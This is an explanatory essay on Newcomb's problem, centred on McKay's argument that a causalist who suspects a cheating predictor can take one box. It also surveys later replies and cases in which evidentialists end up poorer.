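# McKay's "The Causalists Get Rich" and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument in Newcomb's problem

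## Newcomb's problem and the argument from riches

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given what one believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. It has interested decision theorists ever since because two plausible rules for choosing, which usually agree, give opposite answers to it. People who follow one rule mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who follow the other mostly leave with a thousand. The richer group cites this difference in support of its rule, an argument known by the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" Phyllis McKay's short paper *Newcomb's problem: the causalists get rich*, published in the journal *Analysis* in 2004, responds on behalf of the poorer group.

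### The two boxes

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor studied her and predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He is usually right. The agent knows all this, but not what he predicted in her case.

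| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked the reader to imagine a being who had often predicted people's choices correctly and, so far as anyone knew, had never been wrong. Most later writers require less accuracy. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions the story needs, several of which usually go unstated. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts to deliberate, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent has ample time to think, plays only once and cares only about the money.

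She must also know nothing about herself that would reveal the prediction. Suppose she knew that the predictor had asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, that she had said yes, and that such students nearly always take both boxes. She could then infer before choosing that the opaque box was empty, and everyone would tell her to take the $1,000.

### Two ways of valuing an act

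Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being done. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Their followers are called evidentialists and causalists. Both theories average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences (her degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1), but they differ over which credences to use as weights.

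To put the two side by side one needs a notion that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1981 for his own version of CDT. A dependency hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains it, is a complete account of which of the things that matter to the agent her present acts can affect, which they cannot, and how. Write K for a dependency hypothesis, A for an act, P for the agent's credence and v(A & K) for the value to her of doing A when K is true. Summing over all the dependency hypotheses, the two theories value an act as follows:

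EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × v(A & K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × v(A & K)

The dispute is entirely over whether to use P(K | A), the credence in K on the supposition that one does A, or the unconditional credence P(K). Evidentialists use P(K | A) because they let the act count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Causalists don't let it count, on the ground that the agent has no control over which hypothesis is true, so they use P(K).

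An example from the encyclopedia shows why causation needs to be built into the hypotheses in this way. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as settled whatever he does. Neither is a dependency hypothesis. "I will pass if I study and fail if I don't" is much closer to one, and if the student gives it a decent credence, CDT recommends that he study.

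In Newcomb's problem there are just two dependency hypotheses to consider. Either the million is in the opaque box, in which case one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, or the box is empty, in which case they yield nothing and $1,000. Take a predictor who is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and let value go by dollars. For an evidentialist the sums are:

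V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one box by a wide margin, and it would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. With accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, which means R must be greater than 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general formula for this threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT and CDT therefore conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin. People's intuitions may not agree with EDT at such low accuracy. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6, but Neal thinks that many would still take one.

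For a causalist the accuracy of the predictor drops out. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Then:

U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 for every value of q. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates, meaning that it is better whether the box is full or empty.

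What q should be is a slightly awkward question, since an agent who knows how good the predictor is will adjust q as she finds out which way she is leaning. In a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, works this out for the 90% predictor. If t is her credence that she will take both boxes, her credence that the million is there is 0.9 − 0.8t. It therefore runs from 0.9, for someone certain to take one box, down to 0.1, for someone certain to take both. With the payoffs used here, the causalist's figures at three points on that range are these:

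| Credence that the million is there | U(one-boxing) | U(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An evidentialist compares the $900,000 that one-boxers can expect with the $101,000 that two-boxers can expect, but these figures are on different rows of the table. A causalist thinks that the agent is already on one row before she chooses, and that she can choose only between the two figures on that row. Neither side has made an arithmetic error, which is partly why the argument has gone on for so long.

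All of this assumes that the choice cannot affect what is in the box. Lewis stressed that this condition, not the timing of the prediction, makes the case a Newcomb problem. The prediction could come at the same moment as the choice, or even later, so long as the choice had no influence on it. Filling the box the day before is just a good way to ensure this. If the condition holds, he thought it rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same view for a predictor who is certain to be right. On that view, the one-boxer is sure of her million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. If the choice could affect what is in the box, the $1,000 advantage would no longer be guaranteed.

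### The argument from riches

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells imagines two agents who face the boxes once a month for years: Eva, who always takes one, and Casey, who always takes both. Each believes every time that the decision is a one-off and forgets the earlier rounds, so neither can be building a reputation with the predictor. Occasionally the predictor gets one of them wrong, and Eva gets nothing or Casey gets $1,001,000, but in the long run Eva is vastly richer. With the 90% predictor, her average winnings are nearly nine times Casey's.

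Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call the challenge that evidentialists draw from this the best-known argument for EDT. Their own statement of it, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in order to attack, runs roughly like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Anyone can see that this is so.
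3. One-boxing therefore does foreseeably better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.
5. It is therefore rational to take one box, and two-boxing is irrational.

As Wells observes, it follows from the description of the case that one-boxers get more. A causalist cannot attribute this result to luck, since she could have predicted it herself. The problem is the inference from "one-boxers end up richer" (step 4) to "two-boxing is irrational" (step 5). Steps 1 to 3 compare two groups of people, while the conclusion concerns the options open to a single person, and for a causalist those are different comparisons. Casey can agree that people like Eva do better than people like Casey, but deny that Casey would have done better by acting like Eva.

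An evidentialist might try to close the gap with the general principle that it is rational to do whatever maximizes expected return. Wells points out that this begs the question. The "expected return" that comes to $900,000 for one act and $101,000 for the other is just expected value according to EDT, and no causalist will accept at the outset that rational choice consists in maximizing that. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: followers of EDT are richer on average than followers of CDT; the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not; so EDT gives rational advice. In this form the argument assumes neither theory, and it has some plausibility because good decisions tend to leave people better off. But it depends on that explanation being the best one, and causalists offer a different explanation.

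### Lewis's reply

Lewis gave that other explanation its best-known form in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers miss out on the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He accepted that one-boxers "have their millions and we have our thousands", but denied that two-boxers had turned a million down. "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." The two-boxer's opaque box was empty, so she would have had nothing if she had left the thousand dollars behind.

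Lewis took the moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had defended CDT in 1978. The moral is that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, then irrational people will do well. Lewis made one change to their wording, calling irrationality "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational act causes the payment. The predictor pays for what he expects the agent to do, before the agent acts.

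One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which "if" sentences should guide a choice. According to Lewis, one-boxers go by indicative conditionals: I will be a millionaire if I leave the transparent box behind, and I won't be if I take both. Two-boxers rely on counterfactual conditionals: if I were to leave the transparent box behind, I would get $1,000 less than I will get by taking both. Both sets of conditionals are true in Newcomb's problem. The "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt appeals to the indicative ones, which causalists think should not guide the choice.

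Causalists can defend taking both boxes while granting that a person may have reason to become a one-boxer beforehand. Someone who knew well in advance that she would face the predictor would have a causal reason to make herself the sort of person who takes one box, because her character would then influence the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causalist who accepts this and grants that a two-boxer has failed to prepare herself rationally, but who maintains that taking both boxes is rational once the opaque box is full or empty. On this view, the one-boxer gets the million because of her disposition, and her act of taking only one box costs her $1,000.

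Lewis did not think that the reply refutes the argument. His moral was that a good enough predictor can see to it that rational people end up poorer, but he concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently deny this. In their view, anyone who expects the predictor to have pre-rewarded one act and not the other, richly enough to outweigh everything else, already has sufficient reason to do that act, so doing it would not be irrational.

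He imagined a predictor who switches to penalizing evidentialists, announcing that he will now leave a million if and only if he foresees a choice that EDT counts as irrational. Such a game is impossible. If one-boxing were the irrational choice, taking one box would be strong evidence of a million and taking both would be strong evidence of an empty box, so EDT would recommend one-boxing after all. If two-boxing were the irrational choice, the same reasoning would make it the rational one. If the two were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave a million. Two-boxing would then be better by a thousand dollars, so they would not be tied. Evidentialists can lose out through bad luck or a surprise, but not to a predictor who has convincingly told them that he will penalize their way of choosing. Causalists can lose out to such a predictor, as happens in Newcomb's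 problem.

Lewis called the result a "standoff", which seems right for his own exchange with the one-boxers. His reply shows that a causalist can explain her poverty without admitting a mistake, if we assume that what is within her reach depends on what her act can cause. On that assumption, she can count the million as out of her reach. An evidentialist need not accept the assumption. Later writers have tried to resolve the standoff by saying more precisely when one person's winnings are a fair test of another's choice.

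Lewis accepted the evidentialists' premise that causalists end up poorer, but disputed what follows from it. A causalist could instead deny the premise. CDT recommends taking both boxes only if the choice does not affect their contents. As Price and Liu (2018) note in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, if declining the $1,000 causes the million to be there, CDT agrees with EDT that one should decline it. According to Neal, McKay asks whether a flawless record of prediction would give the agent reason to suspect that the choice does affect the contents, likely through cheating. A causalist who suspected this could take one box and be as rich as any evidentialist. Alternatively, a causalist could leave Newcomb's problem as it is and look for other games in which evidentialists foreseeably end up with less, as Wells and Weatherson have both done, and then ask the evidentialists why they aren't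 rich.

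## McKay's argument that a causalist can take one box

This account of McKay's argument rests on a footnote in Neal's paper. McKay suggests that if you faced a perfect predictor in what looks like Newcomb's problem, you might decide that you have reason to think your choice can influence the "apparently past action of the predictor". The influence could work by backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one, but McKay finds that this "brings in a whole host of new problems". Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, gives the grandfather paradox as an example. If someone could send information into the past, he could arrange for his grandfather never to have children, and then he would not exist to send it. McKay turns instead to the possibility that the predictor is cheating.

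Cheating doesn't require backward causation, because the choice comes before its effect. A cheat pretends to have settled the contents of the opaque box beforehand, but he waits to see what the chooser does and then adds or removes the million. A causalist can therefore suspect cheating without changing her mind about causation.

Mackie (1977) had already discussed a rigged box in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*. He considered mechanisms that might explain the predictor's perfect record, including a hidden trapdoor. The "seer", as he called the predictor, always puts the money in, and it drops out if the player also reaches for the other box. Mackie thought it plainly reasonable to take one box in that case. He thought it reasonable to take both if the seer had only been lucky so far, or relied on a psychological theory that a player could occasionally fool. He doubted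 that any mechanism would meet all the story's conditions, and concluded that the situation as people intend it "simply cannot occur".

On Neal's account of McKay's argument, suspicious causalists would get as rich as the evidentialists, but no richer, and one-boxers would still do better than two-boxers. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails because CDT does not commit its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. A suspicious causalist can expect her million even if her suspicion is false, because an honest predictor as good as his record will have foreseen that she would take one box and will have put the million in it. By causalist standards, she has then given up $1,000 because of a mistaken belief.

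### How much suspicion CDT requires

The following calculation is a reconstruction, not McKay's own. Let c be the agent's credence in the cheating hypothesis, which says that the supposed predictor fills the opaque box after the choice, or otherwise lets the choice affect its contents. Suppose that cheating, if it occurs, always works. Then if the predictor is cheating, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If he is not cheating, the agent's choice does not affect the contents. Let q be her credence that the box contains the million, given that he is not cheating.

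U(one-boxing) = c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

As in the ordinary causalist calculation, q cancels out. CDT recommends taking one box whenever c is greater than 0.001, because she gives up a certain $1,000 for a chance c that doing so wins her the million.

A less reliable cheat raises the threshold slightly. Suppose his trick makes the contents match the choice only 90% of the time and mismatch it otherwise. If he is cheating, taking one box then raises her chance of the million from 10% to 90%, which is worth $800,000, so c must be greater than 0.00125, or one in 800. The size of the prize matters much more. Mackie cut the million to $10,000, reasoning that a million might be a curse as easily as a blessing. For that prize, a causalist needs more than 10%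 credence in cheating.

With the usual prize, the threshold is very low. Anyone who actually met a stranger offering these two boxes would probably give some such trick more than one chance in 800, even without hearing about his record. The calculation doesn't change if she also suspects that the stranger never puts money in the opaque box. Her choice cannot influence a box that is always empty, so this possibility belongs with the cases in which two-boxing is better by $1,000.

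The calculation treats c as the same whichever way the agent is leaning, but in some invented cases it isn't. In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, Bostrom describes a predictor who may fill the box either before or after the choice. A second, also very reliable predictor has announced that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will act after her, or she will take one box and he has already acted. If she expects to take both, she should think that her choice will influence the contents, which is a reason to take one. But if she expects to take one, she should think that the contents are already settled, which is a reason to take both. If she is certain that the second predictor is right, c equals her credence that she will two-box, and the two options tie when that credence is 0.001. McKay's chooser doesn't have this difficulty, because her evidence about cheating is a record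 of other people's choices, which supports the same conclusion whichever way she is leaning.

### What a perfect record is evidence for

Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is cheating, and the only alternative she considers is an honest predictor with 90% accuracy. A cheat whose trick always works would have got every earlier case right, whereas an honest predictor had a 0.9 chance of getting each one right, so every correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of cheating by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. To reach the 0.001 threshold, the odds must grow 1,001-fold, which takes 66 correct predictions in a row. After 132, she should think it more likely than not that he is cheating.

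If the honest predictor would be right more than 90% of the time, the causalist needs a longer record of correct predictions before she takes one box. The table shows how many in a row she would need, starting each time from a probability of one in a million.

| Accuracy of the honest alternative | Prize of $1,000,000 | Prize of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 111 |
| 99% | 688 | 1,157 |
| 99.9% | 6,906 | 11,613 |
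| 100% | No record is enough | No record is enough |

The last row is awkward for McKay. An honest predictor who cannot fail would produce the same record as a cheat who cannot fail, so no number of successes favours one hypothesis over the other. A long record can only eliminate the less accurate predictors, and the ratio between the agent's credences in the two remaining hypotheses stays the same as when she started. She will take both boxes only if she began by thinking honest infallibility at least 999 times as likely as cheating. Few people would think this, since conjurers are common and nobody has met an infallible judge of character.

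An honest predictor is much easier to believe in if its accuracy is only moderate. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps in their first inclinations about Newcomb's problem. A predictor with the church membership lists or the town library's lending records might be right about 80% of the townspeople, and nobody's choice would affect the boxes. The predictor's mistakes would refute the hypothesis of a trick that always works. They would not rule out a trick that works 80% of the time, but that trick would produce the same pattern of hits and misses as the honest predictor, so again the record could not support it.

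McKay's argument therefore depends on the predictor's perfect record, not on the one-boxers' riches alone. If a 90% predictor's record contains the expected mistakes, it gives a causalist no new reason to suspect cheating. Unless she already suspected it, she will take both boxes, and the evidentialist can again ask why she isn't rich.

### The objection that this is a different problem

Even if the predictor is perfect, one can object that the suspicious causalist has changed the problem, because Newcomb's problem rules out any influence of the choice on the boxes' contents. Coelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, lists five conditions that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gave for any genuine version of the problem, and one is that the state of the boxes be causally independent of both acts. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in a 1992 passage that Neal quotes, begin their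 discussion of the predictor's powers with the words "Excluding trickery". A causalist who takes one box because she suspects trickery faces a decision on which CDT and EDT agree, so her choice doesn't address the decision on which they disagree.

Pruss (2010), in *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, uses the same division to defend CDT. He suspects that causalists concede too much when they admit that losing out in Newcomb cases is a significant disadvantage of their theory. He separates cases in which the prediction might have been different if the agent had chosen differently from those in which it would have been the same. In the first kind of case, a causalist can have her own reason to take one box, and so need not lose the million, but in the second she still needs something like Lewis's reply.

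The objection has a partial answer. CDT works with the agent's credences, so stipulating that there is no influence isn't enough. The agent must be at least 99.9% sure that there is none, and the record is part of her evidence. Neal's version of the problem does include this condition, since participants have such good evidence about the set-up that they ignore the possibility of being wrong about it. A friend of the agent could supply that evidence by watching the open back of the box from the moment the predictor fills it. If the friend never sees the contents change, c can fall below the threshold, and CDT will again recommend taking both boxes.

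So the objection succeeds against McKay's argument as a solution to the problem Nozick posed. The argument is more effective against the use of people's intuitions about that problem as evidence against CDT. Readers who hear of hundreds of correct predictions and no failures feel strongly inclined to take one box, and evidentialists count this in their favour. But a causalist who privately keeps even a 1% suspicion of a trick ought to feel the same inclination, so we can't use a reader's reaction as evidence against CDT unless we know that she has really set the suspicion aside.

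Coelho goes further and argues that anyone who believes she is facing Newcomb's problem should revise that belief. In his view, the problem requires her to know that she will act as predicted, without relying on any evidence about what she will do. He thinks she could know this only by knowing both the prediction and the act, or by knowing of some mechanism that links what determines the prediction to what determines the act. He argues that if the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no real choice to make, and if her deliberation can still change the outcome, she can no longer know that the prediction will match it. This requirement is too strong, because a track record can make a match probable while leaving a person free to deliberate, even if she has no idea which mechanism is responsible, as the example of the predictor in Neal's town shows.

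### Dummett's "Click!" and the meaning of "cause"

Now suppose that the friend has watched the box, the agent has ruled out every trick she can think of, and the predictor still never fails. Price and Liu argue that a causalist may have to take one box even in this case. Their argument starts from an example that the philosopher Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it contains no bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational for the man to say "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill, even though someone had sealed the envelope the day before.

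Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by adding a charge of tuppence for saying the word. Whether or not the envelope contains a bill, the man is tuppence better off if he keeps quiet. In 1954 Dummett held that causes cannot come after their effects, so he called the connection "quasi-causal". By 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. CDT recommends saving the tuppence on his earlier usage and paying it on his later one, even though the envelopes and bills are the same on both descriptions.

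A causalist must therefore say what makes something a cause. She might use a test that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as the rule that a cause never comes later than its effect. Price and Liu then ask why a rational person should respect that rule in a case where people who ignore it reliably do better. Or she might say that A causes B when doing A is a sensible way to get B. She must then decide whether one-boxing is sensible before she can decide whether it causes the million, and CDT cannot help her decide. Price and Liu think this second answer leads to one-boxing.

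They also deny that stipulating that causation works normally avoids the difficulty. They imagine an evidentialist named Devi, who looks ahead to a long series of rounds and asks the causalist, "Why won'cha get rich?" Once the causalist concedes that one-boxers will get rich, Devi replies that the normal understanding of causation is in dispute in this very case. In a footnote, they allow the causalist to stipulate that there is no unusual causation in her own preferred sense, but say she must then explain why causation in that sense should guide action in so strange a case.

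Devi's test is whether people who adopt a policy for the sake of its reward go on to receive the reward, and in Newcomb's problem one-boxers do. By this test, not every correlation counts as a cause. Suppose that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. People who give up smoking to lower their chance of cancer will carry the gene as often as smokers do, so they will get cancer as often and will have lost the pleasure of smoking. Devi sees that giving up smoking brings no reward, so she smokes.

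Causalists can still resist this argument. According to Neal, advocates of both theories widely agree that one should take both boxes if both are transparent. If taking one box brought the million about, it is hard to see why looking inside first would stop it from doing so. An evidentialist can answer, as the philosopher Arif Ahmed does in a related case, that the agent faces a different problem once she has the information, because her act is no longer a sign of anything she doesn't know. That is a fair defence of EDT, but it explains the change by what the act indicates, as a causalist would expect if the act does not cause the million to be there.

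A causalist also has to give up more to get the million by Price and Liu's argument than by McKay's. On McKay's argument, a causalist who suspects cheating keeps CDT unchanged and revises only a belief about the predictor. To accept Price and Liu's conclusion, she has to let judgements about rational choice settle what counts as a cause in disputed cases. CDT is then no longer a rival to EDT, because it either gives the same answer to Newcomb's problem or is abandoned in favour of EDT.

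### Prediction by simulation

Neal offers a causalist another reason to take one box that requires neither a cheat nor a new concept of causation. He doubts that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy, say 99.99%, by sorting people into categories. A choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. He argues that the predictor would have to scan the participant's brain and simulate her thoughts in the deliberation room in detail to predict such choices reliably. Lewis had called simulation the predictive process "par excellence" in 1979, but he did not consider what it would be like to be the simulated person.

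Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system works and not of what it is made of. On that view the simulated participant is conscious, and her experience is just like that of the real one. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore cannot tell which of the two she is, and Neal gives each possibility a credence of one half. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. Assuming that she cares about the real participant's winnings in either case, the causalist's sum is:

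U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This is close to the result of the cheating calculation with c at one half, which would be $499,000. The extra $500 arises because only a real chooser, not a simulated one, gives up the thousand by taking one box. The threshold is almost the same too. A credence of just under one in a thousand that one is the simulation would be enough for CDT to recommend one box.

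The argument depends on contestable assumptions. If the simulation has no experience, the agent knows she is not the simulation, and Neal thinks she should then take both boxes. Under CDT, she should also take both if a simulated chooser would care nothing for the real participant, though Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can't tell which of the two she is. Physics also may not allow a good enough copy. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect one, and Neal suspects that even a very close simulation of some people would often choose differently from the original.

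Neal also concedes that a participant who might be a simulation is not sure that she is in the standard set-up, so one could refuse to call this a Newcomb problem. He would then say that no Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is possible. Either way, he concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor does not support EDT. He still recommends taking both boxes when predictors work from church lists and library records, and evidentialists remain richer in those cases.

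## Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

McKay's suspicious causalist ends up only as rich as the evidentialists. To use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against evidentialists, a causalist needs a game in which followers of EDT foreseeably end up with less than followers of CDT. Lewis proved that no predictor can convincingly promise to reward whichever choice is irrational according to EDT, but his proof rules out only games of this kind.

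As Wells notes, an evidentialist could still lose money in a game that is not set up in advance to reward either choice richly. For instance, she might learn something before she chooses. EDT values an act partly for what it indicates, and an act cannot indicate what the agent already knows.

### A pension that favours two-boxers

In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz (2012) imagines a pensioner who cares only about what he can spend today. Every morning he receives a pension of either $100 or $1,000. A psychologist who predicts choices with 99% accuracy then offers him two boxes. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $100 if the psychologist predicted he would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. His pension is $1,000 if he took both boxes the day before, and $100 if he took only the opaque one.

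He already knows today's pension when he chooses, so his choice is no evidence about it, and he doesn't care about tomorrow's. That leaves an ordinary Newcomb problem. EDT values taking one box at $99 and taking both at $11, so an evidentialist takes one. A causalist takes both for the extra $10. On most days the evidentialist has $200 to spend and the causalist has $1,010. Allowing for the psychologist's mistakes, the averages are $199 and $1,011.

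Schwarz, a two-boxer himself, thinks it would be unfair to ridicule the one-boxers for this. The causalist takes both boxes for $10, and the large pension is a side effect that the set-up could just as easily have attached to one-boxing. The evidentialist is poor because of what he chose yesterday, when he didn't care about today. If he cared about tomorrow as much as today, he would take both boxes under EDT, giving up $88 of expected bonus for $900 more pension. Schwarz is about right to say only that his story "seems to come close" to a reversed Newcomb problem, because in Newcomb's problem both groups want the million, whereas the pensioner doesn't want the money his choice will bring.

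### Arntzenius's baseball bets

In an example from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), the agent does want the money at stake. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is sure that the Yankees win 90% of them. For each game she must choose one of two bets. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both her bets and the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

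| | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Whichever announcement Mary hears, the Red Sox bet is $1 better. If she follows EDT she will therefore bet on the Red Sox every time. They win one game in ten, so her average result per game is:

0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

A causalist regards the result of the game as beyond his control and asks only how likely each result is. Arntzenius takes it that the announcement alone doesn't alter those odds, so the causalist always bets on the Yankees. His average is:

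0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Mary loses because of the information she receives. Without the announcements, EDT would agree with CDT, and she too would bet on the Yankees. Arntzenius remarks that she would do much better to ignore the predictor, but an evidentialist can't ignore evidence that bears on her bet.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation is coherent. One difficulty of this kind arises if a bettor resolves to bet on the Red Sox if the predictor says she will win, and on the Yankees if he says she will lose. When the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would turn out false, so no predictor can be infallible about a bettor who is free to respond like this.

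But Mary isn't contrary. She bets on the same team whatever she hears, so one of the two announcements is always true. The charge of incoherence counts against an infallible predictor, but the example doesn't need one. Suppose his announcements are right 99% of the time, both for bets that will win and for bets that will lose. After "You will win", EDT values the Red Sox bet at $1.75 and the Yankees bet at about $1.00. After "You will lose", it values them at about −$1.00 and −$1.75. Mary still always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game.

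Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Over 1,000 games, someone who always backs the Yankees is told about 900 times that she will win, while someone who always backs the Red Sox is told this about 100 times. Among bettors told they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Among bettors told they will lose, the Red Sox backers also do better by $1. As Wells explains, Mary expects the Red Sox bet to do worse until she hears the announcement, but EDT recommends the bet only after that, when she expects it to do better.

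This is a good answer if "foreseeably worse" means worse on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. Ahmed defended that reading in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz replies in his 2021 post *Why ain'cha rich?* that scoring a decision rule by its expected payoff on that evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, just tests whether the rule agrees with EDT. The original taunt seemed to need no such premise, because anyone could see who was rich. If the evidentialist sorts bettors by what they have heard, a causalist may ask why she shouldn't also sort Newcomb players by what is in the opaque box, since two-boxers do better in each of those groups.

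The causalist's winnings in this example are also doubtful. Arntzenius assumes that the causalist has no credences about which bet he will place. Suppose instead that he expects to back the Yankees, and the predictor tells him he will lose. He can infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT he should back them. But once he expects to do that, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. Wells shows that after bad news CDT favours the Yankees only if the causalist's credence that he will back them is below one third. A causalist who knows his own habits therefore can't count on always backing the Yankees, or on making 70 cents a game. Wells considers letting the bettors pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. Both would pay and finish equally well off.

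### Wells's coin toss with a light

Wells's own problem does not have this instability, because one option is better by the same amount whatever the causalist believes about herself. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent gets the box whether she chooses to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it.

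Nobody would pay if that were the whole story. But after the distributor has filled the box, a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it, and then sets a light:

| | Predictor foresaw taking it for free | Predictor foresaw buying it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Box holds the invoice | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The agent may look at the light before she decides about the box, or she may pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

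Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor is perfect and that Eva, the evidentialist, sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw it, and since the light is on, the box must contain the cheque. Buying is therefore worth a guaranteed $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds, so that option is worth about $2,667, and she buys the box instead.

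If the light is off, an evidentialist who takes the box for free is certain to get an invoice and lose $4,000. If she buys it, she has a one-third chance of a cheque and an expected loss of about $3,667, so she buys again. Wells derives the same advice with a predictor who is 99% reliable.

Before she looks, Eva thinks that buying would be a mistake. At that point her choice is no evidence about the coin, and according to EDT taking the box for free is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. She also knows that if she looks she will buy, whatever she sees. So she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a round on average. Casey, the causalist, knows that she will be $3,000 better off if she doesn't buy, whatever the box holds. She pays at neither stage and gains $1,000 a round on average.

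The coin determines the contents before the predictor acts, so Eva finds a cheque as often as Casey does. Wells therefore considers the game fair and gives causalists "when it's fair, why ya poor?" as a taunt of their own.

The second stage has the same structure as the baseball bets. The table assumes a perfect predictor and compares people who buy after looking at the light with people who look and take the box for free.

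| Light | Share of buyers who see it | Buyers' average | Share of takers who see it | Takers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1/4 | $3,000 | 3/4 | $2,667 |
| Off | 3/4 | −$3,667 | 1/4 | −$4,000 |
| Either | All | −$2,000 | All | $1,000 |

Buyers do better than takers whether the light is on or off, but they do much worse overall because most of them see it off. With the baseball bets, an evidentialist could say that only the comparisons made after the news matter. Here she also has to choose before the news, and she then goes by the bottom row and pays $2,000 to avoid becoming a buyer. Eva's loss therefore comes from a conflict between what she wants at the first stage and what she would do at the second.

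If Eva could bind herself at the start, say by giving written instructions to a proxy, then under EDT she would take the box without paying the fee and do as well as Casey. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne held in 2004 that being unable to bind oneself can leave someone worse off without showing that her choices are irrational. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so the inability doesn't explain why Eva does worse.

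In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in each, though typically because they have better opportunities to make money. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

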